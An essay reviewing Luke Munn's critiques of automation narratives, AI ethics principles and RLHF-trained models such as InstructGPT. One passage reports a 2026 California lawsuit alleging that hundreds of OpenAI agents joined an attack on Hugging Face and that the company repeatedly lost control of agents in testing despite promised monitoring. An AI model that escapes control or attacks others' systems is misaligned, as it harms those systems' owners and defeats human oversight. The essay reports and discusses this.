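# Luke Munn's critiques of AI ethics principles and the politics of alignment

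## Who Luke Munn is, and the argument of Automation Is a Myth

Luke Munn is a media scholar at the University of Queensland in Australia who writes about digital labor, data infrastructure, online hate and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Munn reports six monographs and 45 articles as lead or sole author on the university profile page *Dr Luke Munn*. The university lists papers on undersea cables and servers, the far-right social network Gab, and the role of a similar network, Parler, before the storming of the US Capitol in 2021. More recent papers cover "bossware", the software employers use to monitor staff, and the riders who deliver for the Asian app Grab. Munn worked at Western Sydney University before moving to Queensland, and now holds a Future Fellowship from the Australian Research Council, a national funding body. The fellowship runs from 2026 to 2030 and pays for research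 on platform labor, meaning work that people get through an app, in a hotter Australia.

Munn often writes about AI ethics principles and alignment. AI ethics principles are the lists of values, such as fairness and privacy, that companies, governments and professional bodies publish to guide how people build and use AI. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system act on intended goals or values. Munn's best-known paper calls the principles useless, and in later papers Munn and several co-authors ask whose values end up in an aligned system. In both critiques, as in an earlier book about work, Munn checks general claims about technology and humanity against particular people in a particular place.

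### What Munn means by a myth

In *Automation Is a Myth*, Munn (2022) tries to discredit a story about the future of work that was selling many books at the time. The introduction opens at a Swiss ski resort, where the historian Yuval Noah Harari tells presidents and chief executives that people once had to struggle against exploitation and will now have to struggle "against irrelevance".

The myth in Munn's title is the idea that automation is a single force that will take every job, everywhere, and affect everyone alike. Munn accepts that automated machines exist and that technology has changed work over the past century. But he argues that the changes have been "piecemeal rather than total", have taken different forms in different places, and have fallen on particular races and genders.

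Munn thinks this version is wrong and harmful, and that its worst harm is fatalism. Change at work comes through "identifiable actors, with certain motivations, making concrete decisions". People who believe the future is fixed stop asking who those actors are and what they want, and stop looking for the other arrangements that Munn thinks are available.

Munn contrasts Harari on the stage with a man smoking a cigarette on a Chinese street at night. The man hauls shared bicycles belonging to Meituan, a delivery and services company, onto a trailer and sets them out in neat rows for the morning rush. He even has to pull one out of a tree. Commuters credit the app, while the man calls himself a "fauxtamaton".

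Munn takes the scene from Raghav's *Bullshit Jobs in China*, which is typical of how the book works. It draws on journalism, patents, computer science papers, business reports and workers' testimony, and interprets them using media, race and gender studies. These sources add texture, but a case chosen to illustrate a point can only show that something happens and explain how, not establish how often. An economist who expects machines to take over a third of the tasks in some occupations is also not repeating the myth Munn attacks, so the argument does little to challenge that forecast.

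Reviewers responded favorably to *Automation Is a Myth*. Ho (2022), a doctoral student in literature writing for a Hong Kong review, called Munn's look at automation "compelling," enjoyed the passage on self-checkouts, and raised no real objection. Ho also remarked that the book does not debate the future or the ethics of technology, which is odd because Munn complains that automation "camouflages its ethics" and ends with a chapter on other futures. Karen Levy, in a March 2023 review for *Social Forces*, presented the book as a demand for specificity about the "what, when, where, and who" of automation. Lata (2023), in *New Media & Society*, admired how it combines sociology with race and gender studies. The publisher chose Levy's and Lata's remarks for its own page, so they show what the reviewers liked but not any doubts they had.

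### Full autonomy

The first of the three fictions the book identifies is that machines will soon run by themselves and make human workers obsolete. Munn replies that work is full of inconsistencies and edge cases, so a machine that handles the usual cases still fails on the rest. Machines also wear out, and Ho quotes the line "Plastic cracks, metal warps, chips overheat." People have to design, repair and restart the equipment, and others have to do the work it can't.

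Munn's cases include machine minders in China, who tend automated equipment and make up for its weak points. The ideal human in this kind of workplace, he writes, "carried out the given instructions to the letter, hour after hour, at pace". Self-checkouts are a more familiar example, since they shift the cashier's work to the customer. Social media companies speak of "the algorithm" blocking a post, while thousands of contractors, some in poor countries, watch the violent videos and read the abuse.

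In Grohmann, in *The myths of automation*, an interview from July 2022, Munn draws the conclusion that seems to me the book's best idea.

Automation does remove "the full worker, on full pay, with full rights". A person still does the job, but as a contractor one or two steps removed from the company, without insurance or benefits, and the company carries no liability. The poorly paid labelers who rank chatbots' answers fit this description well.

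In *Automation Is a Myth*, Munn makes the modest claim that automated systems depend on human work that their owners prefer not to mention. He also makes a bolder prediction: "Increasingly it seems that the horizon of full automation will never be attained." By late 2026 one claim was holding up better than the other, and programming, the work that AI has changed fastest, is a good place to compare them.

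Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied software developers with and without AI tools. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), developers who used the tools increased their coding activity by as much as 180%, but started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. More apps reached the app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match. The gains shrank at each stage because people still do much of the later work.

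Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, they could compare changes at firms that had adopted it with changes at firms that had not yet. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to output or employment. With AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, work piled up at code review, the stage at which someone checks a change before it goes in. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Munn would have predicted something close to this, with the machine speeding up one step and people absorbing the consequences at the next.

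The case of Bun is harder for Munn's argument to explain. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and Jarred Sumner spent a year writing the first version in a language called Zig. In May 2026 Sumner had AI port it, about 535,000 lines, to another language, Rust. Sumner reports on the Bun blog (2026) that the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Sumner discloses a conflict of interest, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, Sumner works there, and the model was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But the port plainly runs. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, searched an installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool, found the names of 563 Rust files, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices.

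Releasing it to everyone else went less smoothly. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, put the bill for the model at $165,000 and noted on July 27 that the last stable release dated from May 12. Between July 9 and that day, the number of open change requests from the project's bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475. By mid-August, according to Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, several promised release dates had passed and more than 5,000 requests of all kinds were open. That looks a lot like Chen and Stratton's bottleneck.

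So the modest claim holds up, with an amendment. The Bun port did need human work, but little for its size, and a well-placed engineer did it rather than a hidden underclass. The bold claim looks much weaker than it did in 2022, and its "never" was rash. A port is a favorable case, because the old program settles what the new one has to do, so a port doesn't show whether AI can decide what to build. But half a million lines of systems code contain a great many of the edge cases that were supposed to defeat automation. Demirer and colleagues also expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks they found.

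### Automation everywhere

Munn argues that technology grows out of local conditions and takes its meaning from them, and objects to the way writers on automation like to describe it as a global wave or age. The book's examples come from China. Munn looks at *shanzhai*, Shenzhen's culture of copying and adapting electronics, and at logistics in Hangzhou. Another chapter examines two uses of automated technology in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has subjected Uyghurs to mass surveillance and detention. Munn argues that productivity and efficiency, the usual reasons for automating, can't explain what the technology is for there, and that understanding it requires the history of the region and its racial politics.

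Call centers make a fair test because companies everywhere can buy much the same chatbots. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) put the world's call center workforce 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, though that does not prove chatbots caused it. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (November 2026) reported that the wider outsourcing industry in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding. That total includes information technology and back-office work as well as call centers, so it can grow while call centers shrink.

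AI may even send some work to poorer countries. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labor across borders more easily once software reduces language barriers. Something similar happened at eBay, where an early AI feature that translated listings raised international exports by 17.5%. If Harrington is right, the same tool can destroy a job in one country and create one in another, and a single figure for "the impact of AI on work" would not show either change.

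All this supports Munn up to a point, but the recent trend is a problem for his argument. In Revelio Labs' 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount fell from a year earlier only in the last eight, with the steepest drop in the most recent. In middle-income countries, call centers used to grow in step with other office work, but since the launch of ChatGPT they have stalled or declined while the rest has kept growing. Local conditions clearly affect when the change comes and how severe it is, but it's less clear that they determine whether it comes at all. A delay in some places is still compatible with the story Munn rejects.

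### Automating everyone

The last fiction Munn rejects is that automation affects a universal "human" in the same way everywhere. He argues that no such person exists in any labor market, because employers had already sorted workers by race and sex before the new machines arrived, and the harm from automation follows those same divisions.

Munn's main case is a single warehouse in the United States, where the new systems led to injuries and dismissals that especially affected Black workers, some of whom organized in response. Amazon, which is also prominent in the argument, uses game-like software to speed up picking, along with a points system and automated firing. Munn stresses that workers' bodies both make this possible and limit it. When their joints and tendons give out or they lose patience, Munn told Grohmann, people work slowly, block the sensors, game the system or walk off the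 job.

In a chapter on gender, Munn widens the argument by asking what counts as work. He writes that engineers and investors have spent decades automating paid jobs on male-dominated sites and have largely ignored women's unpaid housework and care. When automation did enter the home, it followed a masculine vision of the smart house, with a feminized digital assistant.

Evidence from 2026 supports the general point that automation's effects are unequal. According to a UN International Labour Organization working paper cited by Revelio Labs, the jobs most exposed to automation in lower-income countries are few, but they are disproportionately the entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a way into steady employment. Call center work was one such route. Of the call center workers in middle-income countries who change jobs, only 10.8% move up into technical support, customer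 success, or software and data roles, which bring a median raise of between 7% and 13%. Half stay at much the same level, serving customers, selling or doing office work for another employer or department, and typically take a pay cut.

AI's effects may not divide workers exactly along the lines Munn drew. Age matters here as much as gender, and Munn says little about it in his introduction. Revelio's figures don't measure race. Programmers, whose daily tasks AI has changed most visibly, are generally well paid. Chen and Stratton's results give no reason to think that programmers are losing their jobs in large numbers, so the harm may still fall on lower-paid workers. But being exposed to the technology no longer necessarily means being harmed by it, and Munn's book about warehouses and machine minders did not prepare readers for that.

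Munn offers examples of what to do rather than a program. One that Munn mentioned to Grohmann is the Lucas Plan, in which workers at a British aerospace company in the 1970s drew up their own list of socially useful products to make. Munn also named two present-day groups, Data for Black Lives and the Māori Data Sovereignty Network. Each example starts with what a community wants and only then turns to the technology. Munn admitted that the book was "really only the starting point" for the question of what to do.

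## "The uselessness of AI ethics" and the reply to it

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) applied the same distrust of sweeping statements to AI ethics principles. One online directory then listed more than 80 sets of principles, from publishers including the governments of China and Mexico, Deutsche Telekom and the Vatican. Munn argues that these principles have done almost nothing to limit the racial, social and environmental damage that AI causes. He says their wording means too little, the industry they address ignores ethics, and breaking them has no consequences. He adds that they do harm by using up money and expertise that could have gone to something better.

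Despite his paper's title, Munn is criticizing ethical guidelines for AI, not ethics as a field of study. He uses "ethics" in the dictionary sense of "a set of moral principles". The philosopher Björn Lundgren defends the guidelines in a reply, *In defense of ethical guidelines*. He grants that some of them deserve the criticism, but accuses Munn of cherry-picking. He thinks AI guidelines are in their "methodological adolescence" and that the better ones already deal with the faults Munn found.

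### Meaningless principles

Munn starts from Floridi and Cowls's well-known attempt to reduce the many lists of principles to five values: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Nobody opposes these values, but they are hard to define. The Montréal declaration on AI calls for the well-being of all sentient creatures, yet the computing that helps people talk and trade also adds to the carbon emissions that harm other species. Oil and gas companies promote AI in the name of sustainability. Even specialists treat privacy as an umbrella term for many different interests. A company can therefore choose whichever meaning suits the product it has already decided to build, and count the principle as met.

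Lundgren answers that people who disagree about the definition of privacy still agree about many cases of it. Guideline writers can borrow from existing law, such as the EU's data protection regulation, or apply the strictest reasonable meaning. They can also require each company to write down its own policy, enforce it and show it to outsiders. Some vagueness is also unavoidable, because a value like fairness can have several sensible measures that no system can satisfy at once.

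Suppose a test checks two groups of 100 people for benefit fraud, and fraud is more common in the first group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who committed fraud | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, people the test flags | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| All people the test flags | 50 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Innocent people | 50 | 80 |
| Innocent people the test flags | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) |

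The test catches the same share of fraud in both groups, and a flag is equally reliable in both. But an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be accused as one in group B. If the designers raise group B's false alarm rate to 20% to match, the test flags 16 innocent people there along with the 16 guilty ones, so a flag in group B is right only half the time.

No cleverer design gets around this. Write *p* for the share of a group that committed fraud, *s* for the share of fraud the test catches, and *v* for the share of flags that are correct. Then

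false positive rate = *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If a test has the same sensitivity and positive predictive value in each group, its false positive rates must differ whenever the prevalence of what it tests for differs, unless it never flags an innocent person. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and the answer may differ between a fraud check and a cancer screening. Lundgren concludes that a guideline can usefully name "fairness" as the overall aim, as long as it also requires developers to choose a measure and disclose their choice.

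This is a good answer to the charge that principles are incoherent, but a weaker one to Munn's question about who gets to decide what is fair. Lundgren leaves the choice with the developer or the organization using the system, and says end-users can then judge whether they want the product. He admits this works badly when all the available products are alike. It works even worse for the people in the table, who never chose the test. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, had already observed that people have little control over whether a company filters their job applications with AI.

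Lundgren's model requirement on trade-offs also leaves room for interpretation. Developers must ensure that explainability and performance are "appropriately balanced", and despite some added advice for healthcare, policing and recruitment, a company could interpret "appropriately" to suit itself as easily as it could "beneficence". Most of his examples come from a single set of guidelines, with more than 70 requirements. That set shows that guidelines can be specific, which is enough to refute a claim that they are all meaningless. It doesn't show how many other sets are specific, and neither Lundgren nor Munn counted them.

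### Isolated principles and the gap between principles and practice

Munn's second complaint is that the industry would have little interest in even a clear principle. He cites a survey of more than 200 experienced women in Silicon Valley, 60% of whom reported unwanted sexual advances, along with cases of racism at well-known companies. Universities do little better. A study of 12 Australian computing curricula found that they covered professional conduct but neglected larger aims such as the good of society. "Unethical AI is the logical byproduct of an unethical industry," Munn writes, but soon afterwards he says that developers can't be called unethical, since ethical dilemmas never occur to them.

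Those two statements are hard to reconcile. The workplace evidence also supports the conclusion only indirectly, because Munn gives no case in which harassment or racism at a company explains a fault in its product. But Lundgren's reply on this point is no stronger. He notes that some guidelines require companies to establish a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior", but a company with a bad culture is the least likely to comply.

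Munn's more direct evidence comes mainly from two studies of developers. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company built its culture on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. All participants then faced 11 dilemmas, many drawn from a programmers' forum, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the dilemmas.

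Munn reports this correctly but leaves out how little the experiment could detect. The control group had also read that ethics mattered, so the experiment compared the code with a general reminder. Some dilemmas left almost no room for improvement, because none of the students with the code would copy work data to a personal drive and only one of the 34 without it would. On other dilemmas, the samples were too small to distinguish a real effect from chance. On collecting user data, for example, 8 of 29 students with the code picked the first option, against 15 of 34 without it. Munn also doesn't mention the studies from other fields that McNamara and colleagues cite, six of which found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two of which found no effect.

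The study had one positive result. One of its dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that cheated emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognized the story would have written such software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing to. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but developers might learn more from a notorious case than from a list of values.

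The other study Munn cites is by Vakkuri and colleagues, who interviewed six people at five companies developing AI. All six called ethics useful but said their development practices did not take it into account.

Munn stops at the unanimous "no", but the same interviewees all worried that their systems might behave unpredictably, and a developer of healthcare software had cut features to prevent it. Most of the companies kept records to trace who had decided what. One chief technology officer avoided the word "ethics" because everyone understands it differently, so the "no" was partly a reaction to the word. However, the interviewees held their users mainly responsible for avoiding harm, while also thinking that those users would gain nothing from the technical details.

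Munn also quotes a later study of startups, by much the same team, which found "complete ignorance of ethical consideration". *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes that study less starkly. In its account, people at three Finnish healthcare startups sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way of acting on them. One answer was "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule".

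Lundgren doesn't address any of these studies, which are Munn's best evidence. They are small and old, and they can't show that codes never work. But Lundgren gives no examples of developers who changed what they do because of published principles, and someone who claims that principles have this effect should be able to.

Munn does better on operationalization, the work of turning an abstract value into something a team can build, measure or check. He thinks it "difficult or even impossible", and is astonished that the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff could describe privacy and fairness as problems for which engineers have or can develop technical fixes. Encryption, for example, protects privacy in only one sense. Drawing on Krijger, Munn distinguishes two obstacles. Values compete, so a team may have to give up some accuracy to make a system explainable, and even a single value can be hard to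 translate into a feature.

Lundgren replies that Munn demands too much of guidelines. A guideline only has to let someone who is not an ethicist tell whether a team has met the requirement, much as a building inspector can pass a staircase without having designed it. It needn't contain a technical design. This seems right, because once a company commits to equal false positive rates, anyone with the data can check whether it has achieved them. Choosing the measure remains a political decision, as Munn insists, but he should drop the word "impossible".

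### Toothless principles and the law since 2022

In 2019 Google announced an outside council of philosophers, engineers and policy experts to review its AI projects against its principles. The council had no power to veto or halt a project. Munn considers this typical of AI ethics principles, which carry no penalties and seldom change how a company makes money. He calls the result ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing, because a company appears ethical while putting off regulation. Uber and Airbnb had already shown how much a firm can gain by growing faster than lawmakers can respond. Munn cites Paul Nemitz, who regards the focus on ethics as a brilliant corporate move for this reason and wants legislation to follow quickly.

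Lundgren agrees that guidelines alone can't be enforced but denies that this counts against them, since enforcement is a separate job. Governments can write laws that leave room for guidelines. Manufacturers can certify their own products against legal standards, as they do with the CE mark on goods sold in Europe. A company could also make a legally binding declaration that it follows a given set of principles, and become liable if it doesn't. Corrêa and colleagues, who want more regulation, offer medicine as a precedent, because ethical debate there fed into laws and licensing, and doctors can lose their licenses for misconduct. They also report Brent Mittelstadt's serious objection that programmers have no license to lose and no common goal comparable to a patient's health.

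The EU's AI Act is a test of whether ethics principles lead to law or prevent it. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called them "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague", and Munn quotes both remarks. The Commission proposed the Act two years later, and recital 27 of the final text cites the guidelines and their seven principles. Several reappear as legal duties, including human oversight and data governance for high-risk systems. A mention in the preamble can't show how much the guidelines changed the law, and lawmakers might have arrived at the same duties without them. Still, it is hard to call these principles useless, or to say that they held off regulation for long.

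The Act still applies only in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. An amendment this year, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and August 2028 for others. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on August 2, 2026. On the same day, the Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

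The amendment also tightened parts of the Act. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports wider restrictions on non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the delay only gave the EU more time. Supporters of the delay justified it on grounds of simplification and competitiveness, without needing ethics washing.

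In the United States, enforcement has come through older, more general laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. OpenAI had disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and later admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80.

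OpenAI says it is isolating its test environments better and restricting their internet access, and that the July attack affected no customer data. No court has ruled on the allegations, but the case is close to what Lundgren had in mind, since a company's own public assurances have become grounds for suing it. The case also connects two of Munn's complaints. A court can compare a promise of constant monitoring with what happened in July, but it can check very little against a promise to benefit humanity, so companies take less legal risk when they publish vaguer principles.

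The penalties may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents once each, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, and Bonta also wants binding orders and any profits from the alleged violations surrendered, which could cost OpenAI far more. Other plaintiffs have filed similar suits. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced a case in June over the marketing of ChatGPT. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI.

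Munn was right, then, that companies would need the threat of penalties, and in 2022 they faced less of that threat than they do now. But he doesn't mention that law can lead developers to think less about ethics. The healthcare developer whom Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed said that strict regulation had settled most ethical matters in advance, so the team thought about ethics even less.

### The zero-sum premise and the alternatives

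Munn's boldest claim is that AI ethics principles are dangerous as well as useless. "In a zero-sum world", he argues, whatever people spend on principles is taken from better work. He gives no figure for what the principles cost, and no example of a project that lost money or staff to them. The claim would need both, because the philosophers and policy staff who write guidelines would not obviously have been cleaning up datasets otherwise.

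As one remedy, Munn recommends an auditing framework by Raji and colleagues that lets developers check at each stage how well their work matches the organization's principles. This counts against the premise, because an auditor who uses the framework needs principles to audit against. The fear that ethics statements delay legislation is more plausible, but it concerns politics rather than budgets, and the European case gives it little support.

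The auditing framework belongs to the narrower of two alternatives that Munn proposes. Timnit Gebru and others have written "datasheets" that record where a dataset came from, how its makers collected it and what it is unfit for. If a face recognition system fails on dark-skinned people because it was trained mostly on light-skinned faces, developers can build a more balanced dataset. Munn wants accountability to follow, with redesigns, shutdowns, lawsuits and fines. He counts accuracy among the "better-understood terms", but "Truth machines" later questions how well it is understood.

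Munn calls the broader alternative AI justice. It extends beyond the model to the power and inequality around it, on the grounds that a system does good or harm through the society that uses it. He wants companies to work with the people AI harms most, who seldom have a say, such as children, migrants and people of color. He also wants companies to ask who counts as "humanity" when they promise to benefit it.

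Lundgren says that Munn is "knocking on open doors". In a survey of 84 guidelines, 73 included transparency, 68 justice and fairness, and 60 responsibility. Some guidelines already require companies to consult affected groups, and the Montréal declaration opposes domination based on wealth, power or knowledge. This weakens Munn's claim to offer an alternative to principles. However, the survey is very weak evidence that principles work. Munn's complaint was that companies publish principles and carry on as before, so he would expect many guidelines to mention transparency.

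AI justice also has a vagueness problem. In *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, O'Hara (2026), a very different kind of skeptic who doesn't discuss Munn, asks what a conscientious developer should do on learning that AI is complicit in capitalism or racism. Munn's suggestion of consulting the people a system affects is a usable answer, but his suggestion of "confronting the longstanding relationship between capitalism and computation" is about as hard to check as the principle of beneficence.

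Munn soon softened his position in public, though not in response to Lundgren. Mark Hansen of Columbia Journalism School interviewed him for Tech Policy Press, and Hendrix (2022) published the interview as *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*. Hansen asked whether it was fruitless for a body like the ACM to have a code. Munn's paper had called the turn to principles "not just fruitless but a dangerous distraction", but he now said "I wouldn't say it's fruitless" and called a code "good as a starting point", provided that the people using it agree on what the words mean for their own work. He suggested that, for a group of engineers, transparency might mean showing users how a system reaches its decisions, which is operationalization in Lundgren's sense. Munn still wanted fines and other punishments, because "people do what they can get away with", and he had become more doubtful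 that anyone could write ethics for the whole world.

Munn debated the paper with the researcher Erich Prem that December. TU Wien's abstract for the debate, *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), repeats the three complaints and doesn't mention Lundgren. It then raises the question of how to "leverage ethical principles, to move from what to how". This is close to what Lundgren considers the main problem for guidelines, and it implies that the principles are not simply useless.

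## "Truth machines": how training shapes what a language model says is true and good

A week after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the programmers' help site Stack Overflow banned its answers because so many looked right but were wrong. In *Truth machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) begin with the ban and then ask what "accuracy" would mean for such a model. Developers usually measure a model against ground truth, the data or labels they treat as correct. Somebody chose those data and wrote those labels, so Munn, Magee and Arora look for the people who did. Their questioning of accuracy is in tension with Munn's advice from the year before, when he recommended it to developers as one of the better-understood aims.

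The paper's case is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback and released shortly before ChatGPT.

### Who trained InstructGPT

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a program that learned to predict the next word from huge amounts of web text. One of its training datasets consisted of pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. At this stage, the model depends on the judgement of whoever writes and shares things online, and it is more likely to produce claims that people repeat often. Munn and colleagues cite a study in which a model tended to name frequently mentioned places such as America when the right answer was Namibia.

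OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward the answers that human raters prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps. First, about 40 contractors, known as labelers, wrote sample answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, for each of 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers from the model. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. If answers A and B score *a* and *b*, then

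chance that a labeler prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

A labeler is equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores, and has a 73% chance of preferring an answer that leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices labelers made. In the third step, the model answered about 31,000 prompts, and OpenAI adjusted it toward higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that had imitated the labelers. Nobody ranked answers at this stage, and a single score stood in for the labelers' judgement.

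Most of the prompts in the second step and all of those in the third came from customers. Munn and colleagues reason that early customers were probably developers and entrepreneurs with technical knowledge and a credit card. Ouyang and colleagues say that the waiting list started with OpenAI employees.

"Truth machines" is less reliable on the labelers. It describes a "truth factory" of marginalized workers whose details are undisclosed, and calls it highly likely that OpenAI used the same arrangement for them as for the low-paid Kenyans whom journalists had found labeling toxic text. But Ouyang and colleagues published some details. Of the 19 labelers who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and none said they were Kenyan. Nearly 90% had a degree, and about as many said the pay was fair. The survey hardly supports the paper's guess, though it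 can't settle how OpenAI treated the labelers, since the company ran it and half of them didn't reply.

The same appendix contains better evidence for Munn's argument, but the paper doesn't use it. OpenAI chose labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeler judge most of the comparisons, so a disagreement would usually have gone unnoticed, although Munn and colleagues credit the company with a process that allows for disagreement.

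They also expect people with very different backgrounds to give very different answers. The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hadn't screened, agreed 77% of the time and liked InstructGPT about as much. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the second group came from the same agencies. People who agree on the best summary of a news article may also still disagree about abortion, and only about 1% of the prompts used for ranking asked for a moral judgement.

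The last layer is deployment, where OpenAI filters inputs and outputs and other companies build products on the model. A copywriting tool may give a human writer a rough draft to check, while a science tool may be marketed as a way to avoid the reading. The same sentence then gets very different scrutiny depending on the product's design.

### Five theories of truth in one model

Munn and colleagues match these layers to four textbook theories of truth and add a fifth, social construction.

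| Theory | A statement is true if | Where it enters InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Everyone agrees on it | Claims that recur in the web text recur in the answers |
| Correspondence | It matches reality | Labelers know that objects fall and unicorns don't exist |
| Coherence | It fits a wider system of truths | The model completes "Socrates is…" with "mortal" at 99.12% after the usual premises |
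| Pragmatic | It is useful | Labelers look for helpful answers |
| Social construction | Communities and institutions, including powerful ones, establish it | OpenAI selects the texts, the instructions and the users whose feedback counts |

They call the result the "operationalization of truth". The theories become "dials, knobs and parameters" that a company adjusts to suit its customers, its safety aims or its profits. During training, for example, OpenAI's labelers ranked helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed the order for the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about", as Ouyang and colleagues wrote.

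The idea of operationalization is useful, but the table behind it confuses what makes a statement true with what makes a model produce it. An airplane's black box is orange. InstructGPT produced the claim that it is black, presumably because many people, misled by the name, have repeated that mistake. Explaining the error doesn't require giving up any theory of truth.

One of the paper's examples shows how much ordinary accuracy still matters, and Munn's 2022 advice would have helped the paper more here than its five theories. The question, from a test set called TruthfulQA, is what we can conclude about a vaccine if 70% of the people who caught a disease had been vaccinated. InstructGPT answered that the vaccine is effective. Munn and colleagues reply that a person could infer it is ineffective, at least at preventing the disease. Both are wrong, because we can't judge the vaccine from that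 figure without knowing what share of the whole population was vaccinated. Suppose 950 people in a town of 1,000 had the vaccine, and 100 people fell ill, 70 of them vaccinated. Then about 7% of the vaccinated caught the disease, against 60% of the unvaccinated, so the vaccine works very well.

### "Two plus two equals"

In the paper's main experiment, Munn and colleagues sent the words "Two plus two equals" 100 times to every available size of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and allowed one word in reply. Larger models made more mistakes, answering "five" up to a quarter of the time. Human feedback removed the error in every model but one, a version called davinci 002. "One plus one" and "three plus three" produced much less varied answers, which suggests the error came from George Orwell's *1984*, where the Party can declare that two and two make five. The larger models had apparently absorbed more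 text, including this false sum.

The comparison with other sums makes this explanation convincing. It's less clear that the experiment shows truth to be contingent, as "Truth machines" claims. GPT-3 continues texts, and "five" is a fair continuation of a passage that might come from Orwell. When asked what the Party said the answer was, ChatGPT correctly replied "Five", but it never gave that answer to the plain sum, which is a different question.

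Munn and his co-authors also asked GPT-4 to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, and it did. They objected that the model doesn't carry out the steps, so it might just as easily give a convincing proof that 2 + 2 = 5. But when they asked for that proof, GPT-4 declined and invented "devil's addition", an operation that adds an extra 1 whenever a number is added to itself. Under that rule 2 and 2 do make 5, so the answer was correct mathematics rather than the false proof they had imagined.

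Another of Munn and colleagues' charges, that the model presents every response with "unwavering confidence", was doubtful from the start, because Ouyang and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite fault. When they asked InstructGPT what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, they got the answer that nobody could accurately predict it. They suspected that labelers had rewarded humility too much.

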